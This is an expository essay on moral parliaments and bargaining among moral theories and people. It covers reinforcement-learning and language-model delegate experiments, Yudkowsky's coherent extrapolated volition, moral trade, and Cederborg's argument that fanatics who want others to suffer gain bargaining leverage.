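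Rethink Priorities then gave half the seats to delegates who also count harm to farmed animals. By the same arithmetic, Heifer's share falls to about 11% under both expected choiceworthiness and the Moral Marketplace, and to 5% under maximin. MiracleFeet gets about half the money under all three rules.

Maximin cuts Heifer's share furthest because the animal-focused delegates score every charity lower than the GiveWell delegates do. They remain the least satisfied even when they get exactly the division they want, so maximin gives them control of the whole budget even though they hold only half the seats. Doubling all their scores would end this control without changing their moral view.

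Runs like these can show how sensitive a decision is to the rule and reveal causes of disagreement that are hard to see in the abstract. Nobody has an independent answer about how to spend the money, so the results can't be used to determine which rule is right. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest asking participants which rules they find fairest. Their answers would help a public body that needs people to accept its decisions, but they wouldn't settle which rule one person in moral doubt should follow.

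The tool's delegates don't negotiate either. Its Nash rule calculates whether pairs of delegates would both gain by changing how they spend their shares, and Rethink Priorities says that such deals are fairly rare in the tool. The tool leaves out deals that stretch over time, so it can't test the trades across decisions that Bostrom's parliament mostly relies on. Clatterbuck and colleagues add that the tool may misrepresent moral views with absolute prohibitions, because it treats a rights violation as a deduction from a project's score.

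### Trolley problems for learning agents

Earlier, *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2020) used reinforcement learning to train computer programs to vote on behalf of moral theories. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to get higher scores. In the experiment, an agent moves around a small grid while a trolley heads towards a group of people. The agent can let the trolley continue or flip a switch so that it hits one bystander instead. In some versions, the agent can also push a large man in front of the trolley. The utilitarian theory counts everyone who is harmed. The deontological theory, which is based on duties, counts only harm that the agent causes, and treats pushing the man as worse than flipping the switch.

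Ecoffet and Lehman compared two rules. In *Nash voting*, each theory is a player with the same budget of votes for a whole episode. Each player learns to spend its votes to its own advantage, and players can't make deals with each other. Votes count in proportion to the credence in each theory, and the agent takes the action with the highest total. The name refers to Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone, and not to Nash's bargaining solution.

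In the basic trolley problem, each theory spent its whole budget on its preferred action, so the theory with more credence won no matter how many people were on the track. When an episode contained two trolley problems in a row, the theories learned to save votes if the first had low stakes, and the outcome became somewhat sensitive to the number of people.

Another version added a compromise, switching to a track with two people, which scored −2 for utilitarianism and −1 for deontology. Pushing the man scored −1 for utilitarianism and −4 for deontology. Doing nothing scored minus the number of people on the track for utilitarianism and 0 for deontology. Nash voting almost never chose the switch. It sometimes did when Ecoffet and Lehman trained each theory without information about which opponent it would face, which suggests that well-informed tactical voting was part of the problem. Training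 also often failed to reach a stable result.

Ecoffet and Lehman's other rule, *variance voting*, is a form of variance normalisation. They averaged the spread of each theory's scores over all the situations the agent encountered, instead of measuring it separately for each decision. The rule could therefore respond to the number of people even in a choice between two actions. It chose the compromise when the theories had similar credence.

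Under variance voting, adding an option to trigger a "doomsday" often changed the agent's decision from flipping the switch to doing nothing. Neither theory ever favored doomsday, which scored −300 for utilitarianism and −10 for deontology. This has the same cause as in Abdullah's choice of grants, where a terrible fourth grant changed which of the others won. If there are ten people on the track and we measure the spread within that one decision, the agent needs just over 50% credence in utilitarianism to flip the switch without the doomsday option, and about 77% with it. Nash voting didn't have this problem.

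Ecoffet and Lehman chose the theories, wrote the score tables themselves, and tested a range of credences. They measured which actions the trained agents took. Their results show that faults philosophers had found in theory also appear in trained systems, and that neither rule avoids all of them. Ecoffet and Lehman drew the same conclusion and didn't recommend one rule over the other.

Later work has mostly changed other parts of the problem. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for planning a sequence of actions under several moral theories, and applies it to the question of whether to steal insulin for someone who needs it. *Accounting for Context* (2026) adjusts the credence in each theory to the situation and mainly uses expected choiceworthiness to rank the actions.

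### Automated Parliaments

Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler proposed using language models as the delegates. In their Automated Parliament, each delegate represents a moral theory and consists of three models. A generator answers a moral question according to that theory, a modifier rewrites the other delegates' answers, and an evaluator scores every answer from 0 to 1. Each answer passes through all the other delegates' modifiers in turn. Training would reward a modifier for moving an answer towards its delegate's theory while keeping it acceptable to the other delegates.

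The design has no vote trading and picks the answer with the highest credence-weighted total score. Its final step is therefore a form of expected choiceworthiness, although the proposal also describes delegates who believe a lottery will decide.

Ouwerx and colleagues tested only the evaluators. They gave Claude, Bard and ChatGPT 40 moral questions with answers, each scored by people on deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics. The models then scored 20 new answers on all three theories. For comparison, they also scored the 20 answers without seeing any examples, giving one number for all three theories. The table shows the sum of the squared errors.

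| | One score, no examples | Three scores, 40 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 4.60 | 2.98 |
| Bard | 12.23 | 3.39 |
| ChatGPT | 10.60 | 3.78 |

The average reduction in error was 57.3%, but the comparison favored the three-score models. The theories disagree about many of the answers, so even the best possible single score for each answer would leave an error of about 2.8. The 40 examples also helped the three-score models greatly. Always giving each theory's average score from those examples, without reading the questions, would have produced an error of about 3.9, hardly worse than ChatGPT's. The test is therefore weak evidence that the evaluators understood the theories, and no evidence about whether a parliament of such models would reach good compromises.

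### Language models that debate and vote

Zohny (2025) ran complete debates in *Simulating Ethics*. OpenAI's o3 model played all six members of a panel that had to choose a policy for a hospital system with 32 ventilators and 58 patients who needed one. The panellists made opening statements, replied to each other and then voted by secret ballot on four policies.

The first panel consisted of a consequentialist, a virtue ethicist, a care ethicist, a Catholic bioethicist, a nurse and a disability-rights advocate. It voted 4–2 to rank patients by prognosis and break ties with a lottery weighted towards health workers and people from deprived areas. The nurse and the consequentialist preferred to let doctors take a ventilator from a patient who was getting worse. Zohny then replaced the Catholic bioethicist and the care ethicist with a deontologist and a legal adviser. The new panel also chose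 the lottery policy 4–2, but now the nurse and the consequentialist supported it, while the virtue ethicist and the deontologist voted to ban moving ventilators between patients. According to the paper's abstract, all four continuing members changed their final positions, but only three did in the recorded votes.

Zohny takes this as evidence that the choice of members affects the outcome. That may well be true, but each panel met only once, and o3 was on a setting that makes its answers vary between runs. Separating the effect of the new members from chance would take several debates with each panel. Zohny also wrote the descriptions of the panellists, chose the four policies and gave each panellist one vote, so the panel doesn't represent anyone's credences.

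The panellists tried to persuade each other instead of trading votes, as Bostrom's delegates would do. In the second debate, the consequentialist switched after giving more weight to lost public trust, lawsuits and trauma among staff.

Discussion can also shift models' moral judgments when nobody has assigned them a theory. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) put copies of the same model into groups of two or three, asked them to agree on moral dilemmas, and found that they leaned further towards utilitarian answers than single models did. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) found that the format of a debate affects the verdict. In one format, two models take turns, so the second sees the first's verdict before answering, and they stop when they agree or after four rounds. A parliament of language models could therefore favour some theories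 because of how its delegates debate, even if every theory has the right number of seats.

The voting rule sometimes makes little difference. *Addressing the alignment problem in transportation policy making* (2025) had 77 language-model agents, one for each of Chicago's community areas, vote on transport policies. The same policy came first whether the agents ranked five policies, approved five or approved any number, although the last method spread the votes more widely. The agents represented places rather than moral theories, and all three methods were forms of voting, so this result is compatible with the much larger differences in the COVID run.

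*Habermolt* (2026) extended delegation from simulated voters to a public platform where AI agents deliberate on behalf of people. None of these trials tested whether delegates with fixed moral views can reach better decisions by trading votes. Testing this would require a parliament with several decisions on its agenda, and a comparison in which the same delegates vote on the same decisions but cannot make deals.

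## From theories in one mind to disagreements between people

A moral parliament can represent people instead of theories, but credence then no longer determines how many seats each one gets. Someone has to divide the seats on other grounds, such as fairness, what each person has contributed, or how much power each already has.

The outcome can also hurt the parties. A person on the losing side may lose their home or freedom, and may have a fair complaint about how the others treated them, whereas Jane does not harm utilitarianism by voting it down. People can also refuse to take part. Unlike theories in one mind, they usually have a real disagreement point, and they can lie about it, try to improve it before talks begin, or choose to fight instead.

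### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) asked what goal to give a superintelligent AI if its builders could make it pursue any goal they chose. He answered that it should do what everyone alive would want if they knew more, thought faster, had become who they would like to be and had matured in each other's company, wherever those wishes agree.

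A person's extrapolated volition is what they would want if they were better informed, more reflective and aware of more arguments. In Yudkowsky's simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, so his extrapolated volition is to have box B. In a harder case, Fred has decided to kill Steve and tells himself that Steve is a danger to others. In fact he hates Steve, and he believes that hatred is never a reason to kill. A Fred who had outgrown his hatred would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky doesn't count the killing as part of Fred's volition.

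The AI would model each person's mind and estimate how that person's opinions would change if they learned new facts, thought for a year, or matured for fifty years among other people. Since nobody can predict this exactly, the AI would consider a range of possible results. It would give less weight to a wish that varied widely across these results, contradicted itself, or was so far from the person's present views that they couldn't understand it.

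The AI would then look for agreement, weighing how strong and clear people's preferences are as well as how many people share them. A weak and confused preference among 60% of humanity might lose to a strong and clear one among 10%. Preventing something would also require less agreement than bringing it about. Yudkowsky imagines an 80% chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. That would be a reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have, but it wouldn't justify pushing people to fill their lives with cheesecake. If humanity's wishes were too chaotic to predict, the AI should shut down safely.

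Yudkowsky meant this as a first step, in which the AI asks humanity what should replace it. He already had doubts about his rules for weighing wishes when he published them. He thought that if changing the rules required a compromise, people might never escape compromise, because they would have to compromise on how to escape it.

He later revised the proposal in *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry on the reference website Arbital. There he calls the proposal far too complicated for the first advanced AI and suggests it for a second one, after a simpler AI has dealt with the immediate dangers. The second AI would act where most people's extrapolated wishes coincide and otherwise leave things alone. For example, it should stop other machines from turning people into paperclips, since nearly everyone would want that, but it shouldn't interfere with pizza toppings,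 which people would still disagree about.

### A minority that protects animals

Leaving things alone doesn't work for every disagreement. If some people want to protect animals and others want to be free to harm them, doing nothing favours the second group. Yudkowsky turned to Bostrom's parliament here because a small group could trade votes, just as the delegates of an improbable theory can. He therefore thinks vegans don't need to seize control of the AI to make sure it protects animals. Most people would gain little from hurting animals once a superintelligence could provide for them in other ways, so even a small minority with strong objections should prevail.

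In an invented example, animal protectors hold 5 of the 100 seats, and the delegates believe a lottery will decide each issue. For the other 95 delegates, freedom to treat animals as they like is worth 5 points and winning each of 20 other issues is worth 10. For the protectors, winning on animals is worth 100 points and winning each other issue is worth 1. The protectors offer to trade their votes on the other 20 issues for everyone else's votes on animals. The majority accepts because it gains 20 × 0.05 × 10 = 10 points and loses only 0.95 × 5 = 4.75. The protectors lose 1 point and gain 95.

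The majority would refuse the same offer if its freedom to harm animals were worth more than about 10.5 points. The animals' safety therefore depends on how much the majority values that freedom, as well as on how much the minority values protecting them. Yudkowsky's assumption about the majority is plausible for meat, which a superintelligence could presumably replace, but less plausible for wild animals. In *CEV*, Tomasik worries about people who want to keep nature free from human interference, or to spread life through the universe, however much the animals suffer. They may hold these wishes as firmly as the protectors hold theirs.

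The deal also depends on the delegates believing that a lottery will decide the vote. Newberry and Ord's imaginary delegates never find out that no lottery takes place, but people extrapolated to know everything the AI knows would. If 95 delegates expect a majority vote, they have no reason to bargain for five more votes. The builders would have to hold a real lottery or remove this knowledge from the models. Yudkowsky proposes removing some strategic thoughts from the models elsewhere in his revised procedure, so removing this knowledge would fit his approach.

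Yudkowsky also describes a case in which 90% of people would want to own artificial minds as slaves even after full reflection, and would value this so much that the other 10% could offer them nothing that would persuade them to give it up. In 2023 he added that bargaining from a random-dictator baseline would give far too much power to people who sincerely want to harm others.

### Who gets a seat

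The protectors had to use their votes on behalf of animals because the animals had no votes of their own. In both versions of his proposal, Yudkowsky extrapolates the wishes of all living humans and nobody else. In 2004 he argued that the programmers didn't deserve a larger vote than anyone else, and that humanity could decide later whether to give chimpanzees a vote.

In the Arbital version, he gives several reasons for leaving out other mammals. We might be wrong to think that they matter, and if we are right, our extrapolated selves will work that out and protect them. The mammals' extrapolated wishes might also be very strange. He admits that the people who fund and build the AI could use the same reasons to leave out everyone else. If other people's wishes matter, the builders' extrapolated selves will work that out too, and other people's extrapolated wishes might contain something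 horrible. He therefore relies on a further reason, that mammals don't sponsor the project, don't have to permit it and won't get angry if it ignores them.

The dead can't object either, and Yudkowsky leaves them out as well, though he would let the living vote to include them. But he includes infants, uncontacted tribes and people frozen in the hope of later revival, none of whom can currently object. He says that ignoring them seems worse than ignoring the dead, who are also powerless, that they will be present in the future the AI shapes, that their relatives might take offence, and that "everyone alive" is a simple boundary. Animals and people not yet born will also be present in that future. Yudkowsky's boundary depends partly on fairness and partly on who can cause trouble, and neither alone would include all living humans and nobody else.

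In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, Moret asks us to imagine an AI that extrapolates only the wishes of men, or only those of the chief executive of the company that built it. Men might well care about women's interests after ideal reflection, but we would still reject the proposal because those interests would count only as far as men cared about them. Moret thinks that leaving out animals and possible digital minds is wrong for the same reason, and more dangerous. People tend to care less about beings unlike themselves, as factory farming shows, and someone could copy suffering digital minds far more easily than humans can reproduce. He would include any being with a non-negligible chance of being sentient.

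Counting future beings is harder. If the AI tried to satisfy everyone who would exist after it acted, it could create vast numbers of minds with simple wishes and satisfy them. Moret proposes that the AI act at each moment on the wishes of whoever exists then, so new beings would count once they came into existence. Existing beings would know that any mind they created would get a say, which gives them a reason to be careful about which minds they create.

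This prevents the AI from choosing its own voters, but it doesn't settle how much each being should count. Factory farms slaughter more than 70 billion land animals a year, about nine for every living human, so humans could be a small minority if every being counted equally. People might also copy themselves to gain votes, a problem one commenter raises below Tomasik's essay. Another replies that the extrapolated population could foresee a race to make copies and give copies less weight. Under Moret's rule, however, any copies that already existed would help decide whether to discount copies.

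Another option is to give contributors more influence. In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed letting the programmers stop the AI but not steer it, and thought they should get about three attempts at most. In the revised version, everyone who contributed to the project votes yes or no on the result of extrapolating all of humanity, with votes weighted by contribution. They can't edit the result. If they reject it, the AI extrapolates humanity again without those parts of people that would ignore others if they had unchecked power, and the contributors vote once more. If they reject that too, the AI shuts down.

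Tomasik argues that any choice of a parliament's members builds in somebody's values, so the output is arbitrary. That goes too far, since some choices are easier to defend than others and most would rule out turning everyone into paperclips. But he seems right that an AI can't make the initial choice for us, because its builders must first decide whose wishes it consults.

### Whether equal weights would prevent a fight

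One of Yudkowsky's main reasons for including everyone is to avoid giving people a motive to fight over the AI. Suppose Dennis thinks he should own the world. Nobody else has a reason to support him, and anyone else who made the same claim would have just as little support. The obvious rule for them to agree on is one that includes everyone. They will also find it easier to agree while nobody knows what the AI would decide.

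Yudkowsky tests this on people whose values he rejects. He imagines al-Qaeda programmers, cautious enough to fear their own mistakes, asking what advice they would give an atheist American building the same AI. The American wouldn't follow the Qur'an if they told him to, so their best advice would be to extrapolate everyone's wishes, in the hope that better-informed people would all come to accept Islam. Yudkowsky concludes that the programmers should follow this advice themselves.

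A reader's comment on the Arbital page disputes that equal weights are the obvious choice. A rich person could propose weights based on current influence, a traditionalist could propose counting everyone who has ever lived, and someone with many children could propose counting future generations. The commenter adds that the natural rule for preventing conflict is to give each person enough influence that they have nothing to gain by fighting. Equal weights give almost every researcher, investor and regulator involved something to gain by fighting, because equal weights take away most of the influence these people now have.

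For example, a team of 1,000 people might believe it has a 10% chance of building the first superintelligence and using it as it likes. If all 8 billion people have equal weight, the team has one eight-millionth of the total. Members who mainly want long and comfortable lives may not mind, because they would probably get them either way. But for members who want as much of the universe as possible for a purpose others don't share, equal weights reduce the team's expected share by a factor of 800,000. Those members would have reason to accept equal weights only if they expected other people's extrapolated wishes to match their own, or feared what a rival team would do.

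Leaving people out also creates a motive to fight. A commenter on Tomasik's essay warns that if the builders could exclude values they disliked, every group would want to finish first, and they would race instead of working carefully. Tomasik doubts that choosing to cooperate would persuade others to do the same, although he has since become more sympathetic to compromise between value systems.

Weights based on power might do more to keep the peace than equal weights, because they give powerful people less reason to start a fight. But infants and uncontacted tribes, whom Yudkowsky included out of fairness, would get almost no weight. One set of weights probably can't fully achieve both peace and fairness.

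### Moral trade between people who disagree

People can sometimes avoid the argument over weights by trading, since each person starts with what they already have. In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) calls an exchange a moral trade if differences in the parties' moral views make it possible. In the cases most relevant here, each side judges that the trade makes the world better by its own moral view.

In his main example, Victoria is a vegetarian who cares most about animal suffering. Paul gives 10% of his income to fight global poverty and doesn't think animals matter morally. Paul agrees to become a vegetarian if Victoria gives 1% of her income to fight poverty. Paul's small sacrifice brings in several hundred dollars a year for the poor, and Victoria roughly doubles her impact on animal suffering. Either can end the deal at any time.

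Trade can also work between people who directly oppose each other. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun-rights charity and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun-control charity, though both approve of Oxfam. Their gifts would cancel out, like those of the two donors to fertility and contraception charities, so they do better by giving the $2,000 to Oxfam. Ord shows that they don't have to agree on how effective the campaigns are. If each thinks their own side's campaign is twice as effective as the other's, the two gifts together are worth as much to each of them as $500 for their own side. They should still trade if each thinks a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to their own campaign.

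Sometimes no single option is better for both people than acting alone. Suppose two friends can spend Sunday working separately on their own moral projects, which is worth 5 to each of them, or work together on one of the projects. Joint work is worth 10 to the friend whose project they choose and 4 to the other, so neither will agree to just join the other's project. If they toss a coin to choose the project, the expected value for each is 7. They could also take turns each week, or the friend whose project they choose could redirect some charitable donations to a cause the other prefers.

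Ord thinks the main practical obstacle is trust. Victoria has to trust that Paul isn't eating meat in secret, and that he wouldn't have become a vegetarian without the deal. They can handle the first problem with regular checks, or with deposits they forfeit if they cheat. The second is harder, because even Paul may not know what he would have done. Moral trade also creates bad incentives, since someone who doesn't care about animals might start eating meat, hoping that somebody will pay them to stop.

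People have already made moral trades on a modest scale. In the US presidential elections of 2000 and 2004, websites helped voters in different states swap votes. In 2000, a supporter of Al Gore in a safe state could swap with a supporter of Ralph Nader in a swing state. Gore would gain a vote where it might decide the election, and Nader would still get a vote towards the 5% he needed for federal funding. In 2007 a federal appeals court ruled that such swaps were legal. Another site, Repledge, planned to match donations to the two main parties against each other in 2012 and send the money to charity instead, but it closed before anyone could trade. Ord presumes it closed because of unresolved questions about campaign finance law.

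A moral trade only has to satisfy the people who make it, so it can make the world worse according to someone else's moral view. Those who have nothing to offer, such as animals and future people, benefit only if a trader cares about them. Ord expects the benefits to outsiders to outweigh the harms if people of all moral views take part.

### Dividing the galaxies

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill apply the idea to a future in which humanity can settle other galaxies. They imagine that most people want a familiar kind of utopia, where people are happy and free, while a smaller group are total utilitarians, who want as much wellbeing as possible. The majority could turn the Milky Way into its utopia while the utilitarians use all the other reachable galaxies. Both groups would then get a future close to the best possible by their own standards.

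The utilitarians could achieve this even if they began with only 1% of every galaxy. They could trade their 1% of the Milky Way for the majority's 99% of every other galaxy. The majority would gain a little more of what it values most and lose galaxies it has hardly any use for. If there were a billion galaxies within reach, the utilitarians would go from 1% of what they want to all but a billionth of it.

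Large gains like these are possible because the two groups value different things. Moorhouse and MacAskill give other examples. Some people might want planets they can live on while others want to preserve beautiful regions of space, and some might want resources soon while others are willing to wait. People may also differ in how they feel about risk. A minority that cares about digital minds could pay others to treat those minds well, provided this costs the others little.

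The gains from trade are small when both sides want all the resources for rival uses. Suppose two groups each own half the galaxies, and each wants to fill the universe with its own ideal kind of mind and sees no value in the other's. If one group gives the other a galaxy, it loses as much by its own standards as the other gains, so they have nothing to trade. They can do better only if some use of the galaxies appeals to both. For example, one group might want bliss and the other wisdom. If each group valued a society of blissful and wise people at 80% of its own ideal, building that society everywhere would take both from 50% of what they want to 80%. If they valued it at less than half, each would do better to fill its own galaxies with its own ideal.

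Groups with similar views can have less to trade than groups with very different ones. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine Annie and Bob, who both care most about worship but serve different gods, and Claudia, who cares mostly about the environment. Annie and Bob would probably gain more by trading with Claudia than with each other, because worship of one god can't be combined with worship of the other.

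A group's gains also depend on how many others want the same resources. The utilitarians gave up little to get the distant galaxies because nobody else wanted them. Moorhouse and MacAskill worry that more people would want them in a very rich society. Once people have all the comforts they can use, they may want whole galaxies for monuments, for copies of themselves or for an ideology. More wealth won't necessarily make them altruistic. By Moorhouse and MacAskill's figures, billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, around 6% of what their wealth would earn at a 5% return.

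This makes the timing of a deal important. If people bargained today, many might accept a comfortable life and leave the distant galaxies to others. If they bargained after becoming rich, they would already have comfort and might demand galaxies instead.

Moorhouse and MacAskill think that advanced AI could remove some obstacles to trade. It could make contracts impossible to break, so no one would need to check whether Paul keeps his promise, and AI negotiators could find deals that people would miss. Threats could still destroy much of the value that trade creates. Concentrated power is another obstacle, because if only a few people control the resources, most moral views will have no one to bargain for them.

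A majority could also ban something that matters little to it but a great deal to a minority. In the galaxy example, voters who had no use for the distant galaxies might still forbid the utilitarians to settle them. In a parliament with vote trading, the utilitarians could get permission in exchange for giving way on other issues, whereas in a single referendum they would have nothing to trade.

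## Why people who want to harm others gain bargaining power

When delegates expect a lottery to decide the vote, the majority has to offer small groups something for their support. In Yudkowsky's proposal for a superintelligent AI that acts on humanity's extrapolated volition, a few animal protectors could get their way through this kind of bargaining. But a small group that wants everyone else to suffer has the same power. Cederborg (2023) examines the consequences in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*.

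### The fanatics' deal

Cederborg assumes that everything else goes well. Each person has a delegate who represents them perfectly, and the delegates vote once on which successor the AI should build. As in Newberry and Ord's parliament, the delegates wrongly believe that a lottery will decide the outcome.

A few people are fanatics who think that everyone else is a heretic and deserves to suffer as much as possible. They aren't bluffing to get something else. Cederborg compares their view to the common belief that heretics deserve eternal torture in hell. The fanatics most want the greatest punishment the AI can devise, but they would give up a small chance of it for a large chance of a lesser punishment.

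Some invented scores show how a deal comes about. One delegate in 100 represents a fanatic, and the two rows use separate scales.

| | Good future | Lesser punishment | Greatest punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fanatic (1) | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Everyone else (99) | 1 | −50 | −10,000 |

The 99 delegates think that a single vote gives the greatest punishment a 1% chance of winning, and they can remove that chance only by persuading the fanatic's delegate to vote for something else. Without a deal, they vote for the good future and expect 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 10,000 = −99.01. If all 100 delegates vote for the lesser punishment, the 99 expect −50, and the fanatic expects 0.5 instead of 0.01. Both sides gain, so the lesser punishment can win unanimously.

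The lesser punishment can be almost arbitrarily terrible, as long as the AI can devise something far worse. In Cederborg's illustration, the AI creates 10¹⁵ minds for each heretic, designs them so that this heretic cares about them as much as possible, and torments them for 10¹⁵ years. He thinks a clever enough AI could easily devise something worse, so the heretics' delegates would agree to this punishment to avoid the worse one.

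This result is especially perverse because the 99 accept a punishment to avoid a lottery that they falsely believe will take place. If they had refused every deal, the good future would have won by 99 votes to 1. Holding a real lottery wouldn't help, because it would create a 1% chance of the greatest punishment.

The argument depends on exactly what the fanatics want. Suppose a fanatic valued every outcome at exactly the opposite of what the others do. A guaranteed lesser punishment would be worth 50 to the fanatic, but a 1% chance of the greatest one would be worth about 99. No deal could make both sides better off, so a perfectly spiteful fanatic would gain nothing by bargaining.

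Cederborg also assumes that most of the heretics would have to switch their votes, but in the example the fanatic's delegate should accept much less. If two of the 99 joined the fanatic in voting for the lesser punishment, it would appear to have a 3% chance. That is worth 0.015 to the fanatic, still better than 0.01, and the good future would win the actual count by 97 votes to 3. The fanatics get a terrible outcome only if they can hold out for most of what the others would be willing to give up, and the parliament's rules don't determine whether they can.

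### How leverage grows with the harm desired

Yudkowsky gave a simpler version in a note he added to his Arbital entry in 2023. Suppose that 1% of people would create a hell for everyone else, and the other 99% would create a heaven. An ordinary person values the hell at −100, the heaven at +1, and a future with nothing in it at 0. Under the random-dictator baseline, an ordinary person's expected value is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01. They would therefore do better to accept a future worth 0 to them, in which the 1% use all the resources as they like but don't create a hell.

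If hell were worth only −10, the baseline would be 0.99 − 0.10 = 0.89, and an ordinary person would refuse any deal worth less than that. If ordinary people value the future in proportion to the share of resources they keep, the 1% could demand at most 11% of the resources. If the 1% wanted to do ten times as much harm, they could demand all of them.

*A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (Cederborg, 2025) extends the argument with an imagined person, Bill, who believes that everyone else deserves to suffer. The other delegates have to give Bill something to change his vote, and they will give more to prevent worse harm, so whoever wants to hurt others most gains the biggest advantage.

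A reader's comment on Cederborg's first essay suggests a small-scale example of the same problem. Suppose four out of five people would share a cake equally, which is worth 1 to each person, while the fifth would rather spank the other four, which is worth −5 to each of them. If they choose a dictator at random, each of the four expects 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2, so they would be better off giving the fifth person the whole cake.

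These calculations show the most that people would concede, which may be far more than a particular bargaining rule would make them concede. Nash's formula gives a definite answer if we also assign scores to the fanatics. Suppose they value hell at 1, having all the resources for themselves at 0.5, and other people's heaven at 0. They expect 0.01 without a deal. If they receive a share x of the resources, the rule maximises

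(1 − x − d)^0.99 × (0.5x − 0.01)^0.01

where d is an ordinary person's baseline. The best share is x = 0.0298 − 0.01d, up to a maximum of 1.

| Value of hell to an ordinary person | Ordinary person's baseline | Most they would concede | Fanatics' share under Nash's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.89 | 11% | 2.1% |
| −100 | −0.01 | Everything | 3.0% |
| −1,000 | −9.01 | Everything | 12% |
| −10,000 | −99.01 | Everything | Everything |

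With Yudkowsky's numbers, the fanatics get 3% of the future under Nash's rule, although he warned that they could take all of it. A harmless group of the same size that wanted all the resources for itself would get 1%. But the fanatics' share rises as hell gets worse, and they get everything once hell is worth about −9,800. The objection still holds if the AI could build something that bad.

Yudkowsky accepted the objection, calling it more than sufficient reason not to start negotiations from a random-dictator baseline. He added that anyone who can't reliably see the problem isn't smart enough to build this kind of AI, and that he might be one of those people.

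The argument assumes that the same resources can do far more harm than good. If hell were only as bad as heaven is good, an ordinary person's baseline would be 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98, and the fanatics could demand at most 2% of the resources. The assumption seems plausible for people today, since many would refuse an hour of the worst torture even in exchange for an hour of the greatest pleasure. It is less certain for minds designed to be capable of much greater happiness.

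### Changing the voting rule

Telling the delegates that the option with the most votes will win would remove the leverage of a fanatical 1%, but a majority that agrees on everything would then have no reason to bargain. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* describes a bloc of 51% who mildly want the AI to hurt the other 49% as much as possible. The Condorcet criterion requires a voting rule to choose any option that beats every other in a head-to-head vote, so every rule that satisfies it would choose this one. If the delegates expected a lottery, the 51% would readily drop the idea in return for concessions from the minority.

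Majority rule is less dangerous in ordinary politics than it would be for directing a superintelligent AI. Voters elect people to offices with limited powers, and a government that persecuted half the country would risk a civil war, so a majority that only slightly wants the persecution won't support it. A superintelligent AI could carry it out without burdening or endangering the majority. Requiring a two-thirds majority would protect a minority of 49%, but not one of 30%. It would also require a rule for what happens when no option gets two thirds of the votes, so someone would still have to choose a disagreement point.

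### Allowing only Pareto improvements

Another proposal keeps the lottery but lets the delegates vote only for Pareto improvements on a world without the AI. Nobody could vote for hell, because hell would make its victims worse off. But any single person could also remove an option by objecting to it.

Suppose Bob sincerely believes that a world governed by an AI that spares heretics is worse than one with no AI. He considers Dave a heretic, and Dave would rather have no AI than be punished. Every option either punishes Dave or spares him, so either Bob or Dave objects to each one, and the delegates have nothing to vote on. Cederborg argues that this is bound to happen with a large population, because anything a powerful AI does, including nothing, will be worse for somebody.

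Nobody can be sure of that, but among billions of people, only a few like Bob, whom no benefit could compensate, would be enough to empty the list. People who accept compensation leave options on the list, but they get more because of their ill will. Suppose Carl loses 1 point whenever one of his nine neighbours gets a gift and gains 1 point for each gift he gets himself. If Carl gets ten gifts and each neighbour gets one, everyone is better off. If Carl had wished his neighbours well, one gift would have been enough for him too.

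The designers could relax the requirement by ignoring objections from, say, one person in a million. That would leave some options, but it wouldn't distinguish between Bob's objection to sparing Dave and Dave's objection to being hurt. If too few people objected to a punishment, the AI could carry it out.

### Doing nothing unless everyone agrees

The designers could also replace the lottery with a disagreement point at which the AI does nothing if the talks fail. The fanatics then no longer have a 1% chance of hell to give up. In the Nash calculation, fanatics who don't mind other people's happiness get exactly 1% of the resources, however terrible the hell they wanted.

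Each party can veto a deal, because a deal has to leave everyone at least as well off as doing nothing. Suppose that each galaxy other people enjoy is as bad for the fanatics as a galaxy of their own is good. The fanatics will then refuse any deal that gives them less than half the galaxies, and under Nash's rule they get 50.5%, although they are only 1% of the population. If they would rather leave the universe empty than let other people be happy anywhere in it, there is no deal and nobody gets any galaxies.

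The do-nothing baseline removes the reward for wanting to hurt people but creates one for resenting their happiness. It also favours people who are already comfortable. Someone ill or hungry would accept a poor deal rather than wait, while someone rich and healthy can hold out for a better one.

### Leaving out the fanatics

Yudkowsky's fallback procedure keeps the baseline but leaves out those parts of people that would ignore others if they had unchecked power. He argues in the Arbital entry that nobody could consistently complain about this, because anyone who thinks it is acceptable to act without regard for others has no grounds to object when others leave them out.

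This would probably exclude people who simply enjoy cruelty. It's less clear that it would exclude a fanatic who listens to everyone and cares about their souls but thinks justice requires their punishment. The fallback also depends on the contributors noticing the problem and voting against the first result. Cederborg would instead have the AI ignore desires to harm a person unless that person approves.

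### Whether reflection would remove the desire to harm

An AI that follows extrapolated volition would act on what people would want after ideal reflection rather than what they want now, and perhaps nobody would then want to torture heretics. A fanatic might stop hating them if the hatred depends on a false belief about God or about what the heretics have done.

Reflection would have to change almost everyone, because a few fanatics can make up for their small numbers by wanting a worse outcome. If they are 1% of the population, an ordinary person's baseline falls below 0 once hell is more than 99 times as bad as heaven is good. If they are one in a billion, hell has to be about a billion times as bad. If there is a limit to how bad a future can be for someone, a small enough group of fanatics has little leverage, so Cederborg's argument is strongest if there is no limit or the limit is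 extremely high.

In Forethought's essay on convergence and compromise, Moorhouse and MacAskill give reasons to doubt that reflection would lead people to the same moral view. Two people who start in the same spot will still be close together after walking ten metres, but after 100 miles even a slight difference in direction will take them far apart. People have done very little moral reflection so far, so their present agreement may not last. Some might also accept only the kind of reflection that leaves their religion or ideology intact.

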